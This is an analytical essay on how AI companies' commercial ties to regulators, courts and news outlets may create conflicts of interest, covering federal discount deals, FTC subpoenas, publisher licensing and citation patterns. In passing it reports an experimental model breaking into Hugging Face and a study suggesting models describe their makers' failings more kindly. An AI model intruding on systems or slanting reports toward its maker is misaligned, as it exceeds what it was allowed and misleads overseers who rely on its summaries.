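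### What AI may give back

Others argue that AI spreads scarce expertise and frees experts for harder work. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI to calculators and autopilots, which changed what people practise without making their professions worse. An examiner who no longer spends the morning searching for a document can interview its author instead, which also takes skill and is hard for a chatbot to do.

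Some beginners seem to keep what they learn with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than conventionally trained ones, but it studied only six doctors. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites a field study in which inexperienced employees appeared to retain what they had learned with AI help. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors improved while they had the tool, but their rate afterwards was not clearly better than at the start. A regulator with too few specialists might accept even a temporary improvement of that size, as long as it remembered that the improvement depended on the tool.

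Agencies were short of AI specialists long before they had chatbots, so AI tools are not to blame for every gap in regulators' knowledge. Stanford University's AI Index found that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America took government jobs in 2021. In an office with no AI specialist, a lawyer who asks a chatbot to explain how a company tested its model will probably understand the company's documents better. But if the explanation leaves out a weakness in the test, nobody in the office will know enough to ask about it.

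## AI companies as suppliers to the bodies that regulate and judge them

An agency without AI specialists may depend on an AI company for both its tools and explanations of how they work. The US government buys AI products at steep discounts from OpenAI and Anthropic while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates both companies. These purchases create conflicts of interest, but the sums are small, and nobody has shown that the purchases softened an investigation or a court ruling. Information is a bigger worry, because a vendor may learn from the questions officials type and AI companies decide how much of their research outsiders see. Governments also put pressure on their AI suppliers, and the clearest example of pressure so far is of this kind.

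### What counts as regulatory capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because a government can do things they cannot do alone, such as keeping out new competitors. A few companies that each stand to gain a lot will spend money and effort to get such rules, while each member of the public loses too little to fight them. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks, which competed with railways for freight.

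Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a strict test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, show that regulation repeatedly moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. If capture meant only that an industry gained from a rule, a great many rules would look captured. A single lenient decision also proves little, since it may be a mistake or may even be right.

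The most familiar kind of capture relies on self-interest, as when an official goes easy on a company in the hope of a job there. Regulators can also come to see an industry as the people in it do, because the industry supplies most of their information or because they have absorbed its habits of thought. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls absorbing these habits "cultural capture" and suggests that regulators are most open to influence from people they identify with, admire or meet often.

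A company may also gain influence by controlling infrastructure that its overseer needs. In *Could digital platforms capture the media through infrastructure?* (2018), Efrat Nechushtai applied this idea to news organizations that could not operate without services from the technology companies they covered. A regulator that could no longer search its own files without a vendor's model would be in a similar position.

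Carpenter and Moss's test works best for capture through interests. A regulator could miss a harm because an AI summary left it out, without any company having intended the omission. This would not count as capture under the test, even though the harm would still go uncorrected.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts how companies influence AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems policymakers think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned the industry's high status among policymakers, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

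The experts gave informed opinions, not measurements. Supplying AI tools to regulators is not among the channels they named most often, perhaps because the large government agreements came a year later. But several of those channels could operate through AI tools. For example, if officials ask a chatbot which AI risks deserve a hearing, its developer may influence the agenda without lobbying.

### What the government agreements offer

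In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, offered agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. GSA (2025) said the price included training for employees. ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost the government $191 per user a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.91 million. Similar offers for Claude and Google's Gemini followed within weeks.

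By late November 2026 two of the three offers had changed, as the price list in GSA's *Buy SI* shows ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI):

| Product | First offer | Offer in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per user | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

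Agencies can also get Perplexity for 25 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents, both until March 2027.

Under the new ChatGPT and Claude agreements, agencies pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model processes. A GSA official said that the first deals had let agencies try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", and that paying by use was the logical next step. Neither agreement sets a minimum purchase, so an agency can stop using the product without penalty.

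Paying by use makes costs harder to predict. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, writes that agencies are contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". The research firm Gartner complains that vendors do not clearly explain how they calculate token use. Token pricing may also discourage agencies from having a second model check the first one's work, because they pay for both.

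Agencies had little certainty about what would follow the cheap deals. FedScoop noted in 2025 that they would have to pay for ChatGPT after a year or give it up. Anthropic extended its original offer by only a month, to October 31, 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Google's offer expired on November 15, and GSA announced an extension on its website two days later (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

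GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million federal employees covered. It presumably calculates the savings by comparing the discounted prices of several products with their earlier prices, which many agencies might never have paid. OpenAI says more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT by September 2026. The new agreement opens it to about 23 million people, including state, local and tribal employees, and OpenAI is waiving a licence fee of $15 per user a month, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

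Cheap introductory offers have drawn agencies into larger purchases before. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the government's AI agreements to the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave it after cyberattacks in the early 2020s. ProPublica had reported that Microsoft expected agencies to keep the upgrades and pay for them once the free period ended. An AI company can reasonably hope for the same, because employees who have spent a year learning to write prompts for one chatbot will not want to start again. An FDA reviewer complained about having to do so when the agency lost Claude.

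### Whether the discounts amount to capture

On present evidence, the agreements do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test. The companies clearly intended to win customers, but nobody has produced a document or witness suggesting they meant to weaken regulation. Nor has anyone identified a rule or penalty that an agency softened to keep its discount. GSA does not regulate AI companies. It publishes the terms, invites other vendors to apply and lists several competing products, all of which are normal in government purchasing.

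A conflict of interest is a lower standard, because it requires only that an official or agency has another interest that could distort its judgement. A regulator that investigates the maker of its own software has one, even if it behaves perfectly. The agreements are therefore ordinary procurement for most agencies, such as one that uses ChatGPT to answer questions about campsites, but they create a conflict of interest for the few that oversee AI companies.

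A regulator is unlikely to drop a major case to save money on AI tools. At the old price of $191 per user, ChatGPT Enterprise for 1,200 people, roughly the FTC's staff, would have cost about $229,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the FTC's annual budget of around $400 million.

The risk of disruption could influence regulators more than money. The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete algorithms built from improperly obtained data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. If it considered such an order against a major chatbot, officials would know that hundreds of thousands of government employees used the product, perhaps including their own colleagues. They might choose a milder penalty for that reason, and that might even be sensible, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether they were sparing the public disruption or just protecting the company.

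Supplying AI tools can also affect how officials think. The ChatGPT agreement includes training and "enablement resources", so a company with an interest in wide adoption helps to teach officials what AI is good for. Such training is much less sinister than a bribe, but it may do more to shape everyday judgement. The FTC also plans to use lectures from Stanford University and courses run by GSA. Its AI compliance plan gives priority to training that covers AI both as a tool and as a subject of the agency's work.

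### The FTC's investigation of two suppliers

In the summer of 2026, the FTC began a consumer protection inquiry into AI companies under its authority over unfair or deceptive practices, which range from misleading marketing to the way a company charges its customers. On October 15 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each company received a 50-page demand for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. People at other AI companies have received similar demands, and the FTC says more organizations will receive them.

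GSA announced the 40% discount on Claude the day after the FTC demanded the executives' testimony. OpenAI's new agreement was due to take effect on October 1, two weeks before the subpoenas became public. Supplying the government at a discount evidently did not protect either company from investigation.

That is some evidence against the idea that commercial ties make regulators less willing to investigate, but politics complicates it. The president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. The FTC's pursuit of a company the president dislikes does not show that it would pursue one he favours. Its treatment of OpenAI, which has had better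 relations with the administration, may be a better test.

It is unclear whether the investigators use either company's products. Gray (2025) says in *Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-25-21* that the FTC has no custom AI models and that all its AI tools are commercial software or belong to contractors. The plan names no vendor, and neither does the FTC web page with downloads of the agency's 2025 inventory and a separate list of its common commercial uses. Any product names would have to be in those files. Some agencies do name products. For example, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot for tasks such as writing first drafts.

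A product's name does not always show whose model an agency is using. Copilot has relied largely on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft added Anthropic's in 2025, so an agency could use either company's model without having a contract with that company. Government Executive counted 102 uses of Copilot and 25 of Claude across the federal inventory. Agencies filled in the vendor field for only 115 of 445 high-impact uses, according to *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, and some of those entries were placeholders such as "Not available".

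The FTC bars staff from putting agency data into generative AI models that might train on it, which should keep case files out of most free consumer chatbots. Staff may use tools that meet the agency's privacy and security standards.

An FTC lawyer might use an approved version of Claude to summarize 20,000 pages of documents from Anthropic. Finke and Casper's experiment suggests that Claude might describe its maker's failings slightly more kindly than another company's. The lawyer could avoid that by using Gemini, but the same problem could arise if the FTC also subpoenaed Google. As the inquiry spread to more companies, the FTC would have fewer capable models from companies it was not investigating.

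### What a vendor could learn from a judge

This problem is more acute for courts, because a judge's unfinished thoughts are valuable to both sides of a case, and AI companies are regularly parties to lawsuits. According to TechRound, the first ChatGPT agreement covered only the executive branch, while Anthropic's offer was open to all three branches. Courts can now buy ChatGPT on the new terms too.

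A judge preparing for a hearing might ask a chatbot for the strongest reply to each side's argument, then ask more questions about a point that seems weak. Those questions would be a good guide to how the judge was leaning. Ho and Martin worry that an AI company that was a party to the case could read the questions and change its legal strategy, while its opponent could not read them.

Turning off the setting that lets a company train on conversations would not rule this out. Ho and Martin point out that the company may still use conversations to personalize the account, keep them for staff to review for abuse, and later change its terms. A court can also make a company keep data it meant to delete, as a federal court did in May 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records as possible evidence in the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others. The order covered ordinary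 personal accounts, which some judges may be tempted to use, but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

No AI company is known to have used a judge's prompts in this way. A company that did so would risk court sanctions and the trust of every law firm among its customers, so a deliberate scheme seems unlikely. But such conduct would be hard to detect, because an opponent who received an unusually well-aimed brief would probably attribute it to good lawyers. The absence of known cases is therefore not very strong evidence that it hasn't happened.

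### Officials who see a different product

Ho and Martin's other concern is that a vendor could recognize officials and show them a cleaner product than everyone else gets. Uber did something similar to officials who enforced taxi rules. The *New York Times* revealed in 2017 that the company used a program called Greyball to identify officials trying to catch its drivers, based on signs such as frequently opening and closing the app near government offices. Tagged officials saw "phantom cars" that never arrived, so they could not collect evidence by ordering a ride.

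A chatbot company could do this more easily, because it knows which accounts belong to a court or agency. In a case about whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves, for example, a judge might try the chatbot from a court account, where the company had set stricter filters, and conclude that the plaintiffs had exaggerated.

No AI company is known to have disguised its product from judges or regulators. The nearest precedent is from April 2025, when Meta promoted the high ranking of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released to the public. Meta had labelled it experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. Meta was seeking publicity and broke no law, but the incident shows how easily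 a developer can submit one version for judgement and release another.

Officials may see a different product than the public does, even if nobody tries to deceive them. Companies openly sell government editions, such as Gemini for Government, whose models, safeguards and features may differ from those of the consumer version. An investigator who uses the government edition every day could easily assume that the public's experience is similar. Ho and Martin propose several contract safeguards for courts, including limits on vendors' freedom to vary the product for judges.

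### Evidence that the companies control

Even a regulator that used no AI would need information from AI companies, because only they can see most of what happens inside their laboratories. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own work.

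Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what accelerates AI research would interest competitors. But readers cannot check the estimate and have to trust METR's reading of documents that Anthropic chose to show METR and withheld from everyone else. The arrangement did not stop METR from also concluding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

METR is still in a better position than some other outside checkers. Before an agency can use a cloud service, the provider normally needs a security authorization, which depends partly on an assessor's report. Dudley notes that the companies under assessment pay these supposedly independent assessors. METR says that AI companies do not pay it for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. But it can see internal data only if a company agrees, and a company that disliked one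 report could refuse to cooperate with the next.

The FTC does not need that permission, because it can compel a company to hand over documents. But a subpoena has to describe what the agency wants, and an agency that lacks technical staff may not know which documents exist. METR's published findings could help the FTC decide what to ask for, so the two bodies partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

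Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges tend to favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, so a Claude model may misjudge how much another Claude model contributed. A regulator who asked Claude whether the 26% was reasonable would be relying on the same source that helped produce the figure.

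The estimate could be wrong in either direction, since a high figure might impress investors and a low one might reassure regulators. The rise from under 1% is probably more reliable than the exact level, because a rating model that always scored too high would have inflated both figures. If Anthropic changed the rating model between the two estimates, though, part of the rise could come from that change. Regulators could test the estimate by having independent engineers rate a sample of the same work, but they would need access to Anthropic's records.

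### Governments that put pressure on vendors

In the February 2026 dispute over Claude, the US government used its position as a customer against a vendor. After Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards, President Trump's ban covered every federal agency, including those uninvolved in the dispute. A less determined company might have given way, and other vendors could see that refusing might lose them government business.

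After Anthropic refused, a judge ruled that the broad measures against it were unlawful, and by October it had a new government-wide agreement. Its legal battle with the Pentagon continued, but Wilkinson writes that its relations with officials elsewhere in the government appear solid.

The government can also write its demands into contracts. An executive order of July 2025 required agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The General Services Administration (GSA) has since drafted a standard contract clause for AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the clause's treatment of those principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

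A government agency is entitled to require that the AI models it buys be truthful and neutral, but officials then have to decide which answers count as neutral, and they may have a stake in that decision. If a model describes a government programme as a failure, the officials who run it could call that bias. A vendor that wanted to keep its contract might adjust the model to give blander answers on such subjects.

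The change could also affect users outside the government. Training separate models for different customers costs money, so a vendor might make one adjustment and ship it to everyone. A reporter investigating the programme could then get the blander answers too. There is no clear evidence that this has happened to any newsroom or court, and a vendor could avoid it by changing only the instructions for its government edition. Researchers could check by giving versions of a model released before and after a contract dispute the same questions about government policy.

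A government might use its position as a customer to avoid scrutiny of its own conduct, just as AI companies might use their position as suppliers to avoid scrutiny of theirs. Courts and newspapers are supposed to check both governments and AI companies. Newspapers negotiate their own contracts, although some also receive income from AI companies. Federal courts that buy through the government-wide agreements rely on terms negotiated by GSA, an executive-branch agency. If GSA cancelled an agreement during a dispute with a vendor, the judge hearing that dispute could lose discounted access to the vendor's model because of one party's decision.

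## The financial dependence of news organizations on AI companies

Many news organizations now get both money and software from AI companies. News Corp has the largest known deals, but they bring in only about 1% of its revenue. Publishers that rely on Google for readers, news agencies and small non-profit newsrooms depend more on AI companies financially. Nobody appears to have tested whether the money changes what these organizations report about AI companies, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

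### Dependence and influence

A news organization depends financially on an AI company if it gets a large share of its revenue from that company and could not easily replace the money. A newspaper that earns 20% of its revenue from one AI company could survive losing that income if three competitors would buy the same articles, but one that barely breaks even might have to cut reporters if it lost 3% of its revenue and could not replace it.

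Editorial influence means that the money changes what a news organization reports. An outlet that depends on an AI company's money may avoid this if its editors ignore the business side, while a rich publisher may go easy on an AI partner whose money it doesn't need. As with regulators that buy from the companies they investigate, a conflict of interest is much easier to show than its effect.

### Licensing deals

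In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its journalism. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) counts 91 confirmed deals with news publishers up to late July 2026. Most publishers keep the price secret. The values below come from press reports collected in Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), and the companies have not confirmed most of these values.

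| Publisher | AI company | Signed | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| The New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year for three years |
| Times of India's publisher | OpenAI | September 2026 | About $5 million a year |
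| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | September 2026 | About $3 million a year |
| Associated Press | Anthropic | November 2026 | Unknown |

News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and the London *Times*, receives about $100 million a year from its deals with OpenAI and Meta if each pays $50 million. That is 1.1% of its revenue for the year to June 2026, which AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026) puts at $9.03 billion. The estimate is rough, because Meta's figure is a maximum and part of OpenAI's payment is in credits, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025). It also leaves out a deal with Apple of unknown value.

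The payments would be only 1% of News Corp's revenue, but they matter more to its profit, because selling access to existing articles costs little. Before tax, they would come to $25 million a quarter, about 12% of the $215 million in net income that News Corp reported for July to September 2026. A chief executive would have to explain a drop in profit of that size to shareholders.

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories many other outlets publish, is more exposed because most of its revenue comes from licensing. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) relays an Adweek report, citing two unnamed people, that AP signed a deal with Anthropic just before the US midterm elections. On election night, Claude credited AP for up-to-the-minute answers. Accounts differ on whether the deal covers polling data or election results, and neither company has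 disclosed how much Anthropic pays.

AP has also licensed its work to OpenAI and Google and joined Microsoft's marketplace for news content, Digiday reports. With several buyers, AP could probably manage without any one of them. It would be much harder if they all stopped paying at once, which could happen if courts ruled that AI companies may use news articles without permission.

Technology companies have withdrawn money from news before. Facebook promised $1 billion for journalism in February 2021, and the next year it chose not to renew the licensing agreements for its News tab, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero* recounts. AI deals also expire, as Axel Springer's three-year deal with OpenAI will in December 2026. A publisher has the most reason to avoid a quarrel with an AI company when it is negotiating a renewal.

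The terms of newer deals may increase the pressure. Early contracts, such as Axel Springer's, let OpenAI train its models on the publisher's articles. Digiday notes that the 2025 announcements of the *Guardian* and *Washington Post* deals mention only displaying articles in ChatGPT's answers. An AI company that wants to display today's news needs a steady supply of articles, which should help publishers bargain. But some contracts, including Microsoft's, now pay by how often the AI product uses an article. Unlike a flat fee, which is safe until the contract ends, these payments can fall whenever the AI company changes how its product picks sources.

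### Grants, credits and free tools

AI companies also give money to newsrooms that have little to license. In 2023 OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project, which funds non-profit local news, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for its technology. In July 2026 it promised $5 million more and $3 million in credits over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). The first round led to grants for 31 organizations, which would have averaged about $160,000 each if all the cash had gone to them. That could pay for one or two reporters at a small outlet.

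OpenAI also funds a programme at the Lenfest Institute for Journalism that gives grants, engineering help and credits to large city papers, including the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, whose Scribe tool ranks what happens at public meetings. Credits and free tools tie a newsroom to the donor differently from cash, because it can spend the credits only on the donor's products. Once the credits run out, the newsroom has to pay to keep running the tools it has built, rebuild them on another company's model or give them up.

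Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that these partnerships serve the company's mission. They may well do so, but they also help OpenAI's reputation while several newspapers are suing it. Axios has an interest too, because OpenAI licenses part of the Axios archive, gives the outlet AI tools and helped pay for its expansion into cities such as Pittsburgh and Boulder. Axios disclosed this at the end of its article and said that it has editorial independence.

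### Advertising and ownership

Advertising is harder to trace than licensing, because publishers announce licensing deals but seldom say how much each advertiser spends. In one known case, Google's Gemini was among the sponsors of TBPN, a live weekday talk show about technology and business, according to Net Influencer's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI communications strategy*.

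OpenAI bought the tech talk show TBPN in April 2026 for a price that the *Financial Times* put in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that the show was profitable and had expected about $5 million from advertising in 2025, but will wind down its advertising business. TBPN therefore depends on OpenAI for almost all of its funding.

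OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that the contract guarantees this. But TBPN reports to Lehane, and OpenAI announced that the show's team, which discusses OpenAI on air, would also help with the company's communications and marketing.

KQ2 reports that Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, called the promise of independence "irrelevant" because TBPN had never done hard-hitting stories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. TBPN host Jordi Hays responded that "anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*. Hays might well have said the same before the sale. Researchers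 could find out whether the show has changed by comparing the hundreds of hours it broadcast before the sale with the hundreds it has broadcast since.

Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post*, an important check on OpenAI, and is the largest shareholder in Amazon, which runs many of the data centres that AI needs. Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) reports that the paper has published unsigned editorials, podcasts and guest columns in favour of building more data centres, often without clearly disclosing Bezos's interest. This does not show that Bezos asked for them, and newspapers' opinion pages often reflect their owners' general outlook. But readers who did not know about his interest could not take it into account.

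### Readers who arrive through AI answers

Publishers also depend on technology companies for readers. When a search engine answers a question itself, fewer people visit the articles the answer draws on. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) cites a 2026 field experiment by Agarwal and Sen on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The experiment suggests that people click about one in twenty of the links that AI answers cite, well below the rate for ordinary search results.

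Lost readers could cost a publisher far more than licensing brings in. Suppose a newspaper gets 40% of its visits from search, and AI answers remove a third of those. It would lose about 13% of its visits. If its revenue fell in proportion, a licensing fee worth 1% of revenue would replace less than a tenth of the loss. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why Google may have more power over publishers than OpenAI does. Google sends them readers and also pays them for news content, in a pilot that had grown to more than 400 publications by October 2026.

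Carragher also studied which news outlets seven AI systems cite. The measure was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every outlet's percentage share. Four equal outlets score 2,500 (4 × 25²), and a single outlet with the whole market scores 10,000. For each of the five systems in the main data, Carragher compared the index for citations with the index for visits to the same outlets, country by country:

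| System | Concentration of citations relative to visits (median country) |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 times |
| Copilot | 1.60 times |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 times |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 times |
| Grok | 1.23 times |

The systems also favour many of the same outlets. The median correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets was 0.65, compared with about 0.26 if they resembled each other only because both tend to cite popular sites. A small paper that uncovers a problem at an AI company could therefore go uncited by several AI systems at once.

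Carragher estimates that concentration of news ownership in the United States would rise by a third if all US search traffic went through AI Overviews and readers followed the citations. The merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner in October 2026, raised it by about 10%. Carragher's scenario is hypothetical, since nobody has yet shown that traffic follows citations. Some concentration is also unavoidable because each AI answer cites only a few sources. The main data came from a commercial panel whose questions lean towards English and the United States.

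Licensing deals may affect which publishers AI systems cite. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that in June 2026 ChatGPT cited pages from OpenAI's licensed publishers an average of 10.2 times each, compared with 6.9 times for news pages from publishers without any deal. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI had a larger advantage on ChatGPT (112%) than on other systems (45%), so fame alone does not seem to explain the gap. However, OtterlyAI and PressRanger both sell services to people who want publicity, and the association they found may have other causes.

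A publisher that ended its deal might therefore lose citations along with the fee. Investigative reporting would lose little traffic, though, because dated news articles received only about 5% of the citations to licensed publishers, while buying guides, reviews and lists of recommended products received well over half. AI companies may also gain little by citing better journalism. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found that the quality of the news sources cited made no significant difference to users' satisfaction with an answer.

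### Whether coverage has changed

No published study appears to compare outlets' coverage of AI companies before and after they signed deals, or the coverage of outlets with and without deals. The nearest evidence comes from older kinds of commercial pressure. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. The newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years, especially when the recall was serious. Competition from other newspapers reduced the bias.

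That result makes it reasonable to worry about money from AI companies. The result may overstate the danger, though, because carmakers were among newspapers' biggest advertisers, while AI licensing brings in only about 1% of News Corp's revenue. A small newsroom that depends on a grant from an AI company is more like the newspapers in the study.

In Carragher's data from 55 countries, journalists reported more influence from their owners where the largest owner had a bigger share of news traffic (a correlation of 0.36). If AI answers do concentrate readers among fewer owners, this commercial pressure could grow, although a comparison between countries cannot show that concentration causes it.

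Studies have found that news coverage of AI relies heavily on companies, but this reliance began before the deals did. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Companies produce most of the news about AI and employ press officers to spread it, so they can shape coverage without paying any publisher.

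The tone of North American coverage does not suggest that AI companies have bought favorable treatment from the press. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that AI stories there were unusually cautionary compared with those elsewhere, mostly because North American news is gloomier in general. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), which predates most of the deals, found that articles about business and companies' technical development were more positive than those on other AI topics. It also found that US local and specialized outlets were more positive than national ones. Neither study separated outlets by their financial ties, and an outlet can be gloomy about AI in general while treating its own AI partner gently.

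Finke and Casper tested AI models for loyalty to their makers, and researchers could test newspapers in a similar way. They could take a list of scandals at several AI companies and record which outlets covered each one, how soon, how prominently and in what tone. If the *Wall Street Journal* became slower to report Meta's scandals after March 2026, but no slower to report Google's, the Meta deal would be a plausible explanation. Comparing the two companies would control for the paper's general attitude to AI.

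### Lawsuits and critical stories

Publishers with AI licensing deals can still sue AI companies. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI and Microsoft while it licenses its work to Amazon. USA Today Co., which has deals with Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity, sued OpenAI in October 2026. CNN licenses to Meta and Google and has sued Perplexity. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists many more suits, including one by over 30 US local publishers with about 400 titles.

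In all three cases, though, the publisher is suing a company other than the ones that pay it. The suits show that taking AI money does not make a publisher loyal to the whole industry, but they are weak evidence of how it treats a paying partner. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* ended its lawsuit against OpenAI when it signed a deal with the company. Semafor's *Inside the tug of war between AI and news publishers* reported that members of an American publishers' association were planning a copyright complaint against an unnamed AI company, and that many of them had OpenAI deals that made it hard to sue OpenAI directly. Both examples show an effect on legal decisions, which publishers make to protect their own income, and may not apply to reporters, whose job is different.

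A lawsuit can bias coverage against an AI company. A newspaper suing OpenAI for billions of dollars has a financial interest in making OpenAI look bad. Its reporters may ignore that interest, just as reporters at a paper with a licensing deal may ignore theirs, but readers have no more reason to assume so in one case than in the other.

Critical journalism from licensed outlets is better evidence of independence. In August 2025, more than a year into News Corp's deal with OpenAI, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoid beliefs of a man who then killed his mother and himself. The *Atlantic*'s technology editor, Damon Beres, called the magazine's own OpenAI deal a "devil's bargain", according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. Nieman Lab quoted the magazine's union as saying its members were "deeply troubled by the opaque agreement". Axios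 questioned whether TBPN could still get interviews with OpenAI's competitors.

These stories show that the deals do not impose silence, but editors may still have dropped others, and stories that nobody pursued cannot be counted. An editor with three leads and one free reporter might choose a lead that will not annoy a partner, without being told to and perhaps without noticing. The other two leads might have been weaker anyway, so even the editor may not know whether the deal affected the choice.

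Studying scandals that became public could reveal that one paper ignored a story another paper broke, but it would miss stories that no paper covered. Slow changes are the most likely to be missed, because no event forces an editor to cover them. Former newsroom employees might reveal some of the missing stories, as might people who offered the same tip to several outlets and recorded which ones followed it up.

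### AI coverage that philanthropies pay for

People who fear AI fund some of the reporting on it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work for several months at outlets such as Bloomberg, *Time*, NBC News and The Verge. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

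In the autumn of 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that had criticized it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was helping to pay for the reporter. NBC then added a disclosure to the article. Tani's account suggests that OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting.

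The centre says it keeps its funding strictly separate from its fellows' work and never directs assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said fellows answer to editors there. Tani found that some of the fellows' stories were positive about AI and others were critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Critics reply that funders can influence coverage without editing it. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* argues that donors sceptical of AI are paying for stories that amplify their concerns. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the centre has already used its influence by choosing the fellows. That seems right, since a programme that picks young reporters who want to write about AI's risks will probably get more stories about those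 risks, even if nobody suggests an angle. Tani thinks editors should be wary of taking reporters paid by an organization with an ideological view of the subject.

Tarbell's firewall resembles the promises that OpenAI has made to TBPN and that Axios makes to its readers, so accepting one on trust but not the others requires an explanation. But a fellowship has a more direct effect on the amount of AI coverage than a licensing fee does, because it pays for reporting on AI in particular, while the fee goes to a publisher's business side and covers content on all subjects. *Time* and The Verge's parent company have OpenAI deals and have also hosted fellows.

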